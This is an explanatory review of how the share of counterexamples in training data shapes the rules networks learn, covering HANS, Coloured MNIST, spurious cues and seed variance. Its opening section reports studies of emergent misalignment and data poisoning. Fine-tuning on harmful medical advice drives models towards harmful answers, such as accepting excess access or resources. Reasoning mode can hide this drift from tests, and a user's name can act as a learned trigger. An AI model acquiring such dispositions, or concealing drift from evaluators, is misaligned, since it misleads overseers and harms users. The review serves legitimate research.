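Developers usually train language models to be helpful and harmless before releasing them. If someone then fine-tunes a model on harmful answers about one subject, such as medicine, it may also give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The rule here is "give good answers", which the model learned in earlier training, and the harmful answers are the counterexamples. Unlike in the grammar tasks, the counterexamples don't point to a more accurate rule, and the developer wants the model to keep the old one.

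*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) has the most detailed dose-response curves. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 6,000 medical questions each time, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. He then asked the models unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept more access or resources than a task required. The first three rows of the table show the percentage-point change in aligned answers to these unrelated questions, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last two rows show harmful answers to new medical questions.

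| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Llama, no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |

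Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights with this setting on and off. With reasoning on, he found no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the change grew steadily with the harmful share, although the drop at 25% was smaller than the 8 points his test could reliably detect. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the harmful share rose.

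A few hundred tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) were enough to hide most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much, though this estimate is less certain. When a model is tested with reasoning on, its switch point can therefore appear close to 90% even though its weights had already changed considerably at 50%.

With reasoning off, the medical answers come fairly close to probability matching. The model trained on 50% harmful answers gave harmful answers 46% as often as the model trained only on harmful answers. The model trained on 75% gave them 78% as often, but the model trained on 25% gave them only 15% as often. Kaplan generated the answers with a setting that makes a model's likelier words even likelier, which may have suppressed harmful answers when they were in the minority.

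Harmful examples had much less effect in the prompt than in training. Before each question, Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges written as if Qwen had given the answers. Even when all 100 answers were harmful, he found little or no change in Qwen's other answers when reasoning was on.

### Why published thresholds disagree

Other experiments suggest that models tolerate far fewer bad answers. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. When less than half the data was correct, the models became "catastrophically unreliable".

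The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. The 10% result compares fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o, so it includes any harm from fine-tuning itself. In Kaplan's experiment, the original Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests with reasoning on, and the version fine-tuned only on correct advice refused 79%. That difference was within the noise, but earlier research has found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The experiments also used different models, subjects and tests, so the rest of the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

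*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that broad misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect answers in the training data. The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment.

Such quick reversals may partly reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models towards and away from misalignment and found that both changes were very sensitive to such features. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for differences in response length. A dose-response curve could have the same problem if the good and bad answers differ in length, because changing the share of bad answers would also change the typical answer length.

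### Which bad answers, and which model?

Two training sets with the same number and share of bad answers can have very different effects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on sets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. Each set had 5,900 examples, all of them bad. After training on the career set, the model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions on other topics, such as family conflicts and medical emergencies.

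The researchers then estimated how strongly each training example pushed the model towards misaligned answers. When they trained on one selected 5% of the bad data, about 295 examples, up to 60% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with only 20% for another 5%. A random 5% had slightly more effect than the full set. Removing a random fifth of the career data made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

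These selected sets show that the number and share of bad answers are not enough to predict a model's behaviour. But none of the sets contained good answers, so they don't show what the most influential 5% would do if the other 95% of the data were good. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the difference. Influence also depended on the model, as scores calculated with other models were less useful for choosing OLMo's training data than OLMo's own.

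Repetition could partly make up for a small number of examples. Training once on 1% of the data caused little misalignment. But repeating the most influential 1% until the model had received as many updates as with the full set made it almost as misaligned. Repeating the least influential 1% had hardly any effect.

The starting model matters as well. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets with the same procedure. They scored each model by dividing the increase in its misbehaviour rate by the largest increase possible. A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size.

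Both extremes may be misleading. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's layers use a different mechanism from a standard transformer's, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on them. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The other six models still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

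### When dilution makes the effect stronger

Kaplan lowered the share of harmful answers by replacing them with good answers to the same questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead lowered the share by adding unrelated, ordinary chat data to bad advice about finance, medicine and sports. The models were still misaligned, and the subject of the bad advice made a much larger difference than the added chat did.

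Adding counterexamples can even strengthen the effect of the original examples when something in the input distinguishes the two groups. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that was in use in 1838 but has since died out. When Michael asked unrelated questions, the models answered like someone from the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with names that are still in use. This reduced the old names to about 3% of the data, but the rate of nineteenth-century answers rose to over 70% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

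The likely explanation resembles the earlier distinction between random and patterned exceptions. When every request comes from Michael, the old-fashioned answers could go with either his name or questions about birds. The added examples show that bird questions alone don't call for such answers, so the model learns to associate the old-fashioned style with his name. Clarke and colleagues found the same general pattern in a simple regression model with one feature for the task and one for the name.

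In training sets of a fixed size, the old-fashioned style was most common when marked examples made up an intermediate share of the data, and rare when they made up none or all of it. The absolute number of marked examples also mattered. In a related experiment where marked examples taught a model to answer in German, the same share could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one.

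## What happens when the test data show the opposite pattern?

A network that follows an approximate rule scores 1 − r on a test where a share r of the items break the rule. Every item in the reversed set in the earlier example broke the rule, but in many published tests only some items do, so the same score can mean different things on different tests.

| Learner (two equally common labels) | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 90% | r = 100% |
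|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the approximate rule | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a fully reversed set, a score near zero suggests that the network follows the approximate rule, and a score near chance may mean that it has no rule for these items. A score near 100% means that it follows the exact rule, or another rule that gives the same answers on the test items. At r = 50%, following the approximate rule and guessing give the same overall score, so researchers can tell them apart only by scoring the items that obey the rule separately from those that break it.

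Wrong labels in the test set also lower the top score, to 75% if a quarter of them are wrong.

### Coloured MNIST

The best-known reversed test for images has labels of this kind. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made it from MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Digits 0–4 get the label 0, and digits 5–9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels switch to the other value.
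3. Each image gets a colour based on its final label, normally red for 1 and green for 0. The colour is the wrong one for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.

Shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in all three sets. Colour predicts it 85% of the time across the two training sets, if they are equally large, and 10% of the time in the test set.

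Shape contradicts 25% of the training labels and colour contradicts 15%, so colour is the better cue for a learner that sees only the training data, even one that can use both cues. For example, the shape of a red 3 favours the label 0 by 3 to 1, but its colour favours the label 1 by about 5.7 to 1. Together, they make the label 1 almost twice as likely as 0. Colour outweighs shape in this way whenever the two disagree, so the best strategy is to go by colour every time. An ideal learner would switch to shape only if colour contradicted more than 25% of the training labels.

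| | Training sets | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Networks with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Networks that saw only greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Networks with invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

Going by colour instead of shape raises accuracy by ten points in training but lowers it by 65 points on the reversed test. The ordinary networks came close to going by colour alone. Their training accuracy was 2.4 points higher than colour allows, which suggests that they also memorised some images. Their test score of 17.1% is what they would get if they went by shape on about 11% of the images where the cues disagreed. The greyscale networks came within two points of the highest accuracy that shape allows, so shape was not too hard to learn.

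Colour is the best predictor of the label in the training data here, so more of the same data would not make a network that relies on colour switch to shape. The network needs other information. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, gets this information from the difference between the two training sets. It adds to the loss a penalty that is small only if the same final classifier is best for both sets. Colour fails this condition because 80% of red images have the label 1 in one set and 90% in the other. Shape meets it because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both.

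*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable cue and shape the changing one, reversing the original test. The method's failures were more visible in that version, so its success on the original test is not good evidence that it finds stable cues in general.

### Word overlap and HANS

The best-known reversed test for language comes from the 2019 experiment mentioned earlier, in which BERT judged whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both premises contain all the words in the hypothesis.

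*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, and found 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The hypothesis followed from the premise in 2,158 of these and did not follow in 261, so the rule "if the words overlap, it follows" had a counterexample share of 10.8%. The counterexamples made up only 0.07% of all the training pairs.

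Of those 261 pairs, 133 were weak evidence against the rule because the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can learn that a missing negation means a contradiction and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Without those 133 pairs, the counterexample share is 5.6%.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out which rule networks had learned. It contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs made from 30 templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half the pairs, so r is 50% for HANS as a whole. Only the half where the hypothesis doesn't follow is a reversed test.

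After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was right on 95–99% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. When it doesn't follow, BERT scored 4% if the hypothesis was a run of consecutive words from the premise that didn't form a grammatical unit, and 16% on each of the other two types. Three older kinds of network scored 1–11% on the pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. Crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, scoring 75% when the hypothesis follows and 77% when it doesn't, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

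BERT accepted every false conclusion that swapped the subject and object. It did better on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where it rejected 39% of the false conclusions. But it also rejected 23% of the true conclusions in a similar template with "and", so it may have been more likely to reject conclusions from such sentences in general, rather than better at distinguishing true ones from false ones.

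### How many counterexamples would have been enough?

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs made from the same templates as HANS to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS. About half of the new pairs were counterexamples, which raised the number of counterexamples from 261 to about 15,000 and their share of overlapping pairs from 10.8% to about 47%. The experiment tested no shares in between, so the switch point could be anywhere in that range.

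The 100% also overstates how well BERT had learned the exact rule, because the added pairs and the test pairs came from the same templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT still got every swapped subject and object right, but it replaced one approximate rule with another that was specific to passive sentences. If the added data had only true conclusions from passives, BERT accepted all the false ones, and if the data had only false conclusions, it rejected all the true ones.

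Longer training may also reduce the number of counterexamples a network needs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, as in earlier work, but noted that training for more than ten epochs significantly improved its HANS scores. This fits the two-feature model, in which the switch point falls as training continues.

### Do newer models still follow the overlap rule?

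In ten runs with different seeds, Min and colleagues found that BERT averaged 52% accuracy on HANS, about the same as guessing, while predicting that the hypothesis followed in 94.7% of the pairs. These figures imply an accuracy of about 97% on the half of HANS that follows the overlap rule and about 7% on the half that breaks it.

GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without any fine-tuning for the task. Even if it got every example right in the half of HANS that obeys the word-overlap rule, it must have got about 64% of the other half right, so it was not simply following that rule. Because it did not learn the task from MNLI's training set, these scores don't show how it would respond to the 10.8% counterexamples there.

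Newer models that do learn the task from MNLI can still fail. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the half of HANS that breaks the rule. Using written guidance about the task as a training signal raised the scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. These scores are far above BERT's, but even with the guidance the models got about half of the pairs wrong.

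*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests some of the latest models by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs from the sentences. On MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns and 64% without verbs. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% and 60%. On ANLI, a harder set that people wrote to fool earlier models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 25% without nouns, while Grok kept 38%.

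Removing the nouns from MNLI items does not create a reversed test, because the remaining words sometimes determine the answer. As with HANS, a model's preference for a particular answer can distort its overall score. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of items, up from 38%. Correcting for this shift reduced its loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points.

### A patch on some of the dogs

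HANS and Coloured MNIST each test networks at one or two shares of counterexamples. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) varied the strength of a cue in much smaller steps. They added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, then trained a small image network from scratch on the dogs, ships and automobiles. They varied the share of dogs with this patch across 17 values from 0 to 100%, and at each value tested the network on ships with the patch and dogs without it.

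As more of the dogs in the training data had a patch, accuracy fell on both patched ships and dogs without a patch. The networks quickly came to mistake patched ships for dogs, but they continued to recognise dogs without a patch until nearly all the dogs in training had one.

The design of the training data explains this difference. Dogs without a patch contradict the rule "no patch means no dog". But no ship or automobile in training had a patch, so the rule "a patch means a dog" had no counterexamples, whatever share of the dogs lacked one. A network that answered "dog" whenever it saw a dog's shape or a patch would have been right on every training image. On the test images, it would have recognised all the dogs without a patch and labelled all the patched ships as dogs.

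This is the "either" rule from the ten-symbol task, where adding one type of counterexample barely improved accuracy on the other. Reducing the share of patched dogs makes the patch less useful, but never penalises a network for relying on the patch. Adding a few patched ships to the training data would probably have worked better. Bacha and George describe training one network at each share, so small steps in their curves could be due to chance.

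In real data, items with and without a cue may differ in other ways. Patients with a pacemaker, for example, differ from other patients, so a network could do worse on one group for reasons unrelated to seeing the pacemaker. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, avoid this problem by editing the test images. They use an image generator to add or remove the pacemaker while leaving the rest of the X-ray almost unchanged, then measure how much the classifier's confidence shifts. To check the method, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the cue. If the method works, the shift should be largest for the classifiers trained on the 100% data.

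### Finding the cue in the first place

All these tests need someone to suspect a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
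2. A second model checks the code. The program then keeps only patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program looks at training examples that have the pattern but a different label, which are the pattern's counterexamples. It keeps the pattern if the classifier gives these examples the associated label more often than it does examples without the pattern.
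4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The pattern passes if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The third step is a small reversed test built from the training data. The fourth is the text version of removing the pacemaker.

On MNLI, the method rediscovered the overlap and negation cues. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. On film reviews, it found patterns in the data that the classifier did not use. A correlation in the training set therefore does not reliably show what a particular network has learned.

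The method can find only cues that the language model generates and can express in a line of code. The rewriting step also removes several cues at once by default, so part of the effect attributed to one cue may come from another.

### Has the network learned the exact feature anyway?

A network may detect the exact feature but give it too little weight in its answer. To test for this, researchers retrain only the last layer, from scratch, on held-out data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. If accuracy on counterexamples rises sharply, the earlier layers must already have carried usable information about the exact feature.

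Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested last-layer retraining on the waterbird photographs. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they measured accuracy in the worst of the four groups. An ordinary network scored 68.8%, which is above chance, so it relied only partly on the background. With a new last layer it scored 91.1%. A network trained with group labels to raise accuracy in the worst group scored 90.6% before retraining and 90% after. On all six datasets, such training methods gave an advantage of at most one or two points once every network had a new last layer. These methods seem to work mostly by changing how the last layer weighs features, and they do little to improve the features themselves.

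Ranking networks by their score before retraining can even put them in the wrong order. On the celebrity portraits, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest accuracy in the worst group before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest accuracy in that group afterward.

But the network may have learned about birds before it saw the waterbird data, because it had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had never trained on the waterbird set and gave it a new last layer, and it scored 88.2% in the worst group. When they trained the whole network on the waterbird data before replacing the last layer, the score rose only to 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on the waterbirds even with a new last layer, though on the portraits they scored much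 closer to the pretrained networks. The evidence for hidden knowledge of the exact feature is therefore strongest where the networks could have learned that feature in pretraining.

Retraining the last layer also gives the network new counterexamples, which account for most of the gain. Earlier work had found an improvement even when the held-out data appeared as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining helped by itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the two sets had the same balance of groups, but large gains when the held-out set was better balanced. The features could support a better rule, but a new last layer trained on data with the original balance did not learn it.

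Results on HANS are more modest. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had found to build balanced groups from MNLI, and retraining the last layer on those groups raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. BERT normally scores 52–55% on HANS, so that gain would leave it far below the 100% it reached when the whole network trained on pairs from the HANS templates. BERT's last layer may not contain the information needed to do better, or the balanced groups may have had too few of the right counterexamples to reveal it.

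An exact feature can also be easier to read in an earlier layer than in the last one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers were often far more useful than the last layer when the test data differed from the training data. Even without examples from the new data, classifiers built on earlier layers often did nearly as well as a last layer retrained on such examples. If a new last layer doesn't improve a network's score on a reversed test, the network may still compute the exact feature in an earlier layer.

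## Is the change gradual or sudden, and why do identical runs end differently?

Networks that differ only in their random seed can get opposite scores on a reversed test set, which makes graphs of score against the share of counterexamples hard to interpret. A sharp jump in such a graph can have at least three causes. Every run may change steeply at about the same share. Each run may land in one of two groups, with the share affecting only the odds of landing in each. Or the scoring method may turn a small change in the network into a large change in the score.

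### Two groups and shifting odds

Suppose every run ends with a score of either 5% or 95%, and the chance of a high score rises from 10% to 90% as the training data change.

| Chance of a high score | Mean score | Most common score | Chance that three seeds agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 73% |
| 30% | 32% | 5% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% and 95% equally | 25% |
| 70% | 68% | 95% | 37% |
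| 90% | 86% | 95% | 73% |

The mean score rises smoothly across the five settings, although no run scores near 50%. The most common score jumps from 5% to 95% once a run is more likely to score high than low. A study that trains one network in each setting has a 57% chance of finding a single clean jump from low to high scores, but a repeat of the study would often find the jump in a different place.

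Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers trained either to count from one number to another or to add long numbers, with the answer's digits in reverse order. The counting networks trained on sequences of length up to 30 and were tested at length 60, while the addition networks trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40. For each model size, the researchers trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add.

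On addition, success became possible suddenly as models grew, then gradually became more likely. The smallest models all failed the longer test. At three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that choose which parts of the input to combine), some runs suddenly did very well while others still failed. Increasing model size further mainly raised the share of runs that succeeded. Mean accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common accuracy jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

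In the counting task, mean accuracy fell over part of the range as the models got wider, then rose again. The successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded in the range where the mean fell.

These experiments varied model size, not the share of counterexamples, and neither task had an approximate rule with exceptions. The statistical point still applies, since any average can hide two groups, but the curves may have a different shape when the share of counterexamples varies.

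Another experiment in the paper comes closer, because it varied the training data. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the weights at the top of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They then trained 20 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. With 10%, they split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all scored above chance. A model three times as large improved more gradually and never split clearly, so the same task does not always produce two groups.

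### When the score creates the jump

Exact-match scoring, which counts an answer only if every digit is right, can make gradual progress look sudden. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 1.5% of the time. Raising the per-digit accuracy to 99% raises that figure to 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the lowest probability the network gave to any correct digit or symbol. The runs often still formed two groups under this score, so exact-match scoring was not the only cause of the split.

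A choice between two answers has a similar cut-off at even odds. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained language models with 11.5 million weights on children's stories, in which *she* normally follows a girl's name. They replaced *she* with *he* after girls' names at three rates and measured the margin, the log-probability of *she* minus that of *he*.

| *She* replaced with *he* | Average margin | Equivalent chance of *she* over *he* |
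|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.68 | 98% |
| 43.7% | 0.27 | 57% |
| 64.5% | −0.38 | 41% |
| 100% | −2.99 | 5% |

The margin declined steadily, although the number of networks that lost the rule would suggest a sudden change. Between the two middle rows, the margin fell by only 0.65, but it crossed zero. By the researchers' criteria, none of the three networks had lost the rule at 43.7%, while all three had at 64.5%. The researchers did not count the 64.5% result as a valid test, because that edit had also damaged unrelated abilities in two of the networks.

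Li and Sreedhar also tested the rule that *an* comes before a vowel, by changing *an* to *a* in more and more of the places where the rule applies. Their experiment is one of the few to report every run across a range of counterexample shares. The shares below are calculated from their ratios of supporting to contrary evidence.

| Counterexample share | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
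| 4% | 95% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 52% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 67% |
| 68% | 66% | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| 76% | 28% | 13% | 47% | 29% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scores cover the whole range and don't form two groups. A network that treated all words alike and always chose the more common form would drop from 100% to 0% when the share of counterexamples passed 50%. The intermediate scores suggest that the networks stopped applying the rule to some words or sentences before others. Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional runs that behave differently, and the experiment didn't test any shares between 4% and 52%, where the decline began.

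### Question formation with fifty seeds

The question-formation experiments from 2024, described earlier, show that a mixed training set can lead some seeds to learn the grammatical rule and others to learn the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. The networks had to copy a mixture of statements. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause in the middle, and the rest were right-branching, with any such clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

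Qin and colleagues made five training sets that differed in the share of right-branching statements. Each set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, and they trained 50 networks on each for 300,000 updates. All the networks correctly answered new questions like those in training, but they differed on a reversed test set, where the simpler rule gives the wrong answer.

When 1% of the statements (500) were right-branching, the networks were much less likely to learn the grammatical rule than when every statement was centre-embedded. At 10%, some of the runs with stable scores ended near 100% on the reversed set and others near 0%. At 99%, the networks consistently followed the simpler rule.

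When the training data had no centre-embedded statements, accuracy was about 25%, roughly chance on this test. This qualifies the earlier account of this case. The networks failed to learn the grammatical rule, but many of them probably didn't follow the simpler one consistently either.

Many runs never settled. Some networks swung widely between the two rules until the end of training, even as the learning rate fell. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in a network's reversed-set score between consecutive checkpoints, which were 2,000 updates apart. Mixed training sets produced more unstable runs. The final score of such a run depends on when training stops.

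The two groups are clear only after the unstable runs are removed. The split is probably real, though it describes only some of the runs. Removing unstable runs could favor scores near 0% or 100%, which have less room to move than scores near 50%. But it doesn't guarantee two groups, because networks trained on very few sentence structures were stable without reaching either extreme.

The variety of the copied statements also affected the outcome. When all of them were centre-embedded but they had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the networks memorised, applying the grammatical rule to structures like those they had seen and guessing on the others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the grammatical rule. When 99% of the statements were right-branching, greater variety again took the networks from memorising to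 unstable training to reliably settling on a rule, but it was the simpler rule.

These experiments are evidence that competing influences in the training data can make runs with different seeds turn out differently. They can't show how many counterexamples that takes, because none of the training sets contained any.

### Thirty runs at each counterexample share

The most direct evidence comes from Chou and Hoang, who trained 30 networks with each of three shares of counterexamples in the training data. In their task, the exact rule depends on whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, and the approximate rule uses only the largest number. The table shows how many runs reached 100% on the reversed set.

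| Transformer | 50% counterexamples | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The one-layer, one-head networks learned the exact rule more often when there were more counterexamples, while the two-layer networks learned it less often. At 50% counterexamples, the two-layer, two-head networks never learned the exact rule, even though the largest number no longer predicts the label and so there is no easy rule to learn instead.

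Chou and Hoang suggest that the easy rule helps because a network that confidently predicts the 90% of examples that follow it learns mainly from the counterexamples, as in the two-feature model. The 90:10 split alone would then make the counterexamples' push on the network at least nine times as strong as that of the other examples. In the two-layer, two-head networks, it was about 17 times as strong on average by the end of training. They say this evidence is only correlational.

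Another explanation would also fit. A network has to learn which numbers are odd both to use the largest number and to follow the exact rule. At 50%, nothing rewards a network for learning it one number at a time. Teaching networks which numbers are odd before training them at 50% would be one way to tell the explanations apart.

A version with three labels is consistent with both accounts. The label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the easy cue was the remainder after dividing the first number by three. A cue that is right less often than chance is still informative. Two-layer, two-head networks learned the exact rule in 93% of runs when the cue was right 15% of the time, in none when it was right 33% of the time (chance), and in 90% when it was right half the time.

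The pattern depends on the task. When Chou and Hoang used only numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at 50% counterexamples. In another three-label version, where the largest number was the cue, a one-layer design did better than any two-layer design.

The results also depend on what counts as success. Chou and Hoang checked each run every 100 epochs and counted it as a success if it reached 100% at any check. With stronger weight decay and 10% counterexamples, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the easy rule. The success rate is therefore 70%, but it drops to 20% if a network must also keep the exact rule after finding it.

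Even with 30 runs, the rates are imprecise. For the two-layer, two-head networks in the table, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0–11%, 27–61% and 59–88%. These intervals fit either a steady rise or a jump somewhere between 50% and 30%, and three shares are too few to distinguish them.

### A split can depend on when training stops

In the runs that succeeded at 10% counterexamples, the score on the reversed set first fell to near zero and later rose. The rise began after a few hundred epochs in some runs and after more than 10,000 in others. It was abrupt in some and gradual in others. If every run changes suddenly but at a different time, stopping them all at the same epoch produces one group that has succeeded and one that has not, even if every run would have succeeded eventually.

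In grokking, a network generalises only after a delay, and the length of that delay can vary between runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic. In one set of ten runs, all the networks learned to add numbers they had not seen together, but their accuracy jumped at different times, between epochs 320 and 760. Stopping at epoch 500 would have made some of these runs look like failures.

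In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) found that networks both succeeded and failed at a different kind of task. The networks predicted how a row of zeros and ones changes over time, where each cell's next value depends on whether it and its two neighbours contain an odd or even number of ones. Gray hid the correct answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, so a network could learn it only from the errors that a wrong guess caused later in the row.

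After 50 epochs, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the hidden answer, and mean accuracy on it was 10.6%. Gray then trained networks for 220 epochs on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Much of the original split therefore came from too little training. But for two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a consistent alternative rule, so too little training does not explain every failure. In a second task, with chains of symbolic operations, results varied continuously across seeds instead of splitting into successes and failures.

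Neither Gray nor Ootani varied the share of counterexamples. Ootani did vary the share of all possible sums that the networks trained on, and the results show that a few seeds can be misleading. For (a × b + c × d) modulo 7, none of three runs succeeded when trained on 5% of the sums and all three succeeded at 10%, which looks like a sharp threshold. For a related problem modulo 10, none of three runs succeeded at 20%, but three succeeded when Ootani trained ten. If the true success rate is 30%, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

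*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports a "sharp phase boundary" after testing 384 combinations of settings, nearly all with one seed. Most networks generalised when weight decay was at least 1.0, and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But the experiment tested only four values of weight decay, and the percentages combine networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show how the odds of generalising change for any one setup. When Kataria repeated ten combinations with five seeds each, the time to generalise typically varied by 8%. The largest variation was 18%, near the supposed boundary, where chance could decide whether a network generalised within the limit of 150,000 updates.

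### What makes identical runs diverge?

Different results from different seeds don't show whether the starting weights or the order of the data caused the difference. Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both cite a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues that separated the two effects in fine-tuned language models. It found that the two contributed about equally to differences in performance on new data, though this may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

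Runs can end differently even when they start from the same weights. All of Ootani's runs started from the same published weights, and the seed determined only which problems were in the training set and their order, but some runs generalised and others didn't.

Even runs with the same seed can end differently. Ootani repeated 300 runs with identical starting weights, data and data order, but used four processor threads instead of one. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The outcome changed in 49 of the 300 pairs, although the number of successes was similar (74 with one thread and 81 with four). Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome in 19 of 100 pairs, although the totals were 86 and 85 successes.

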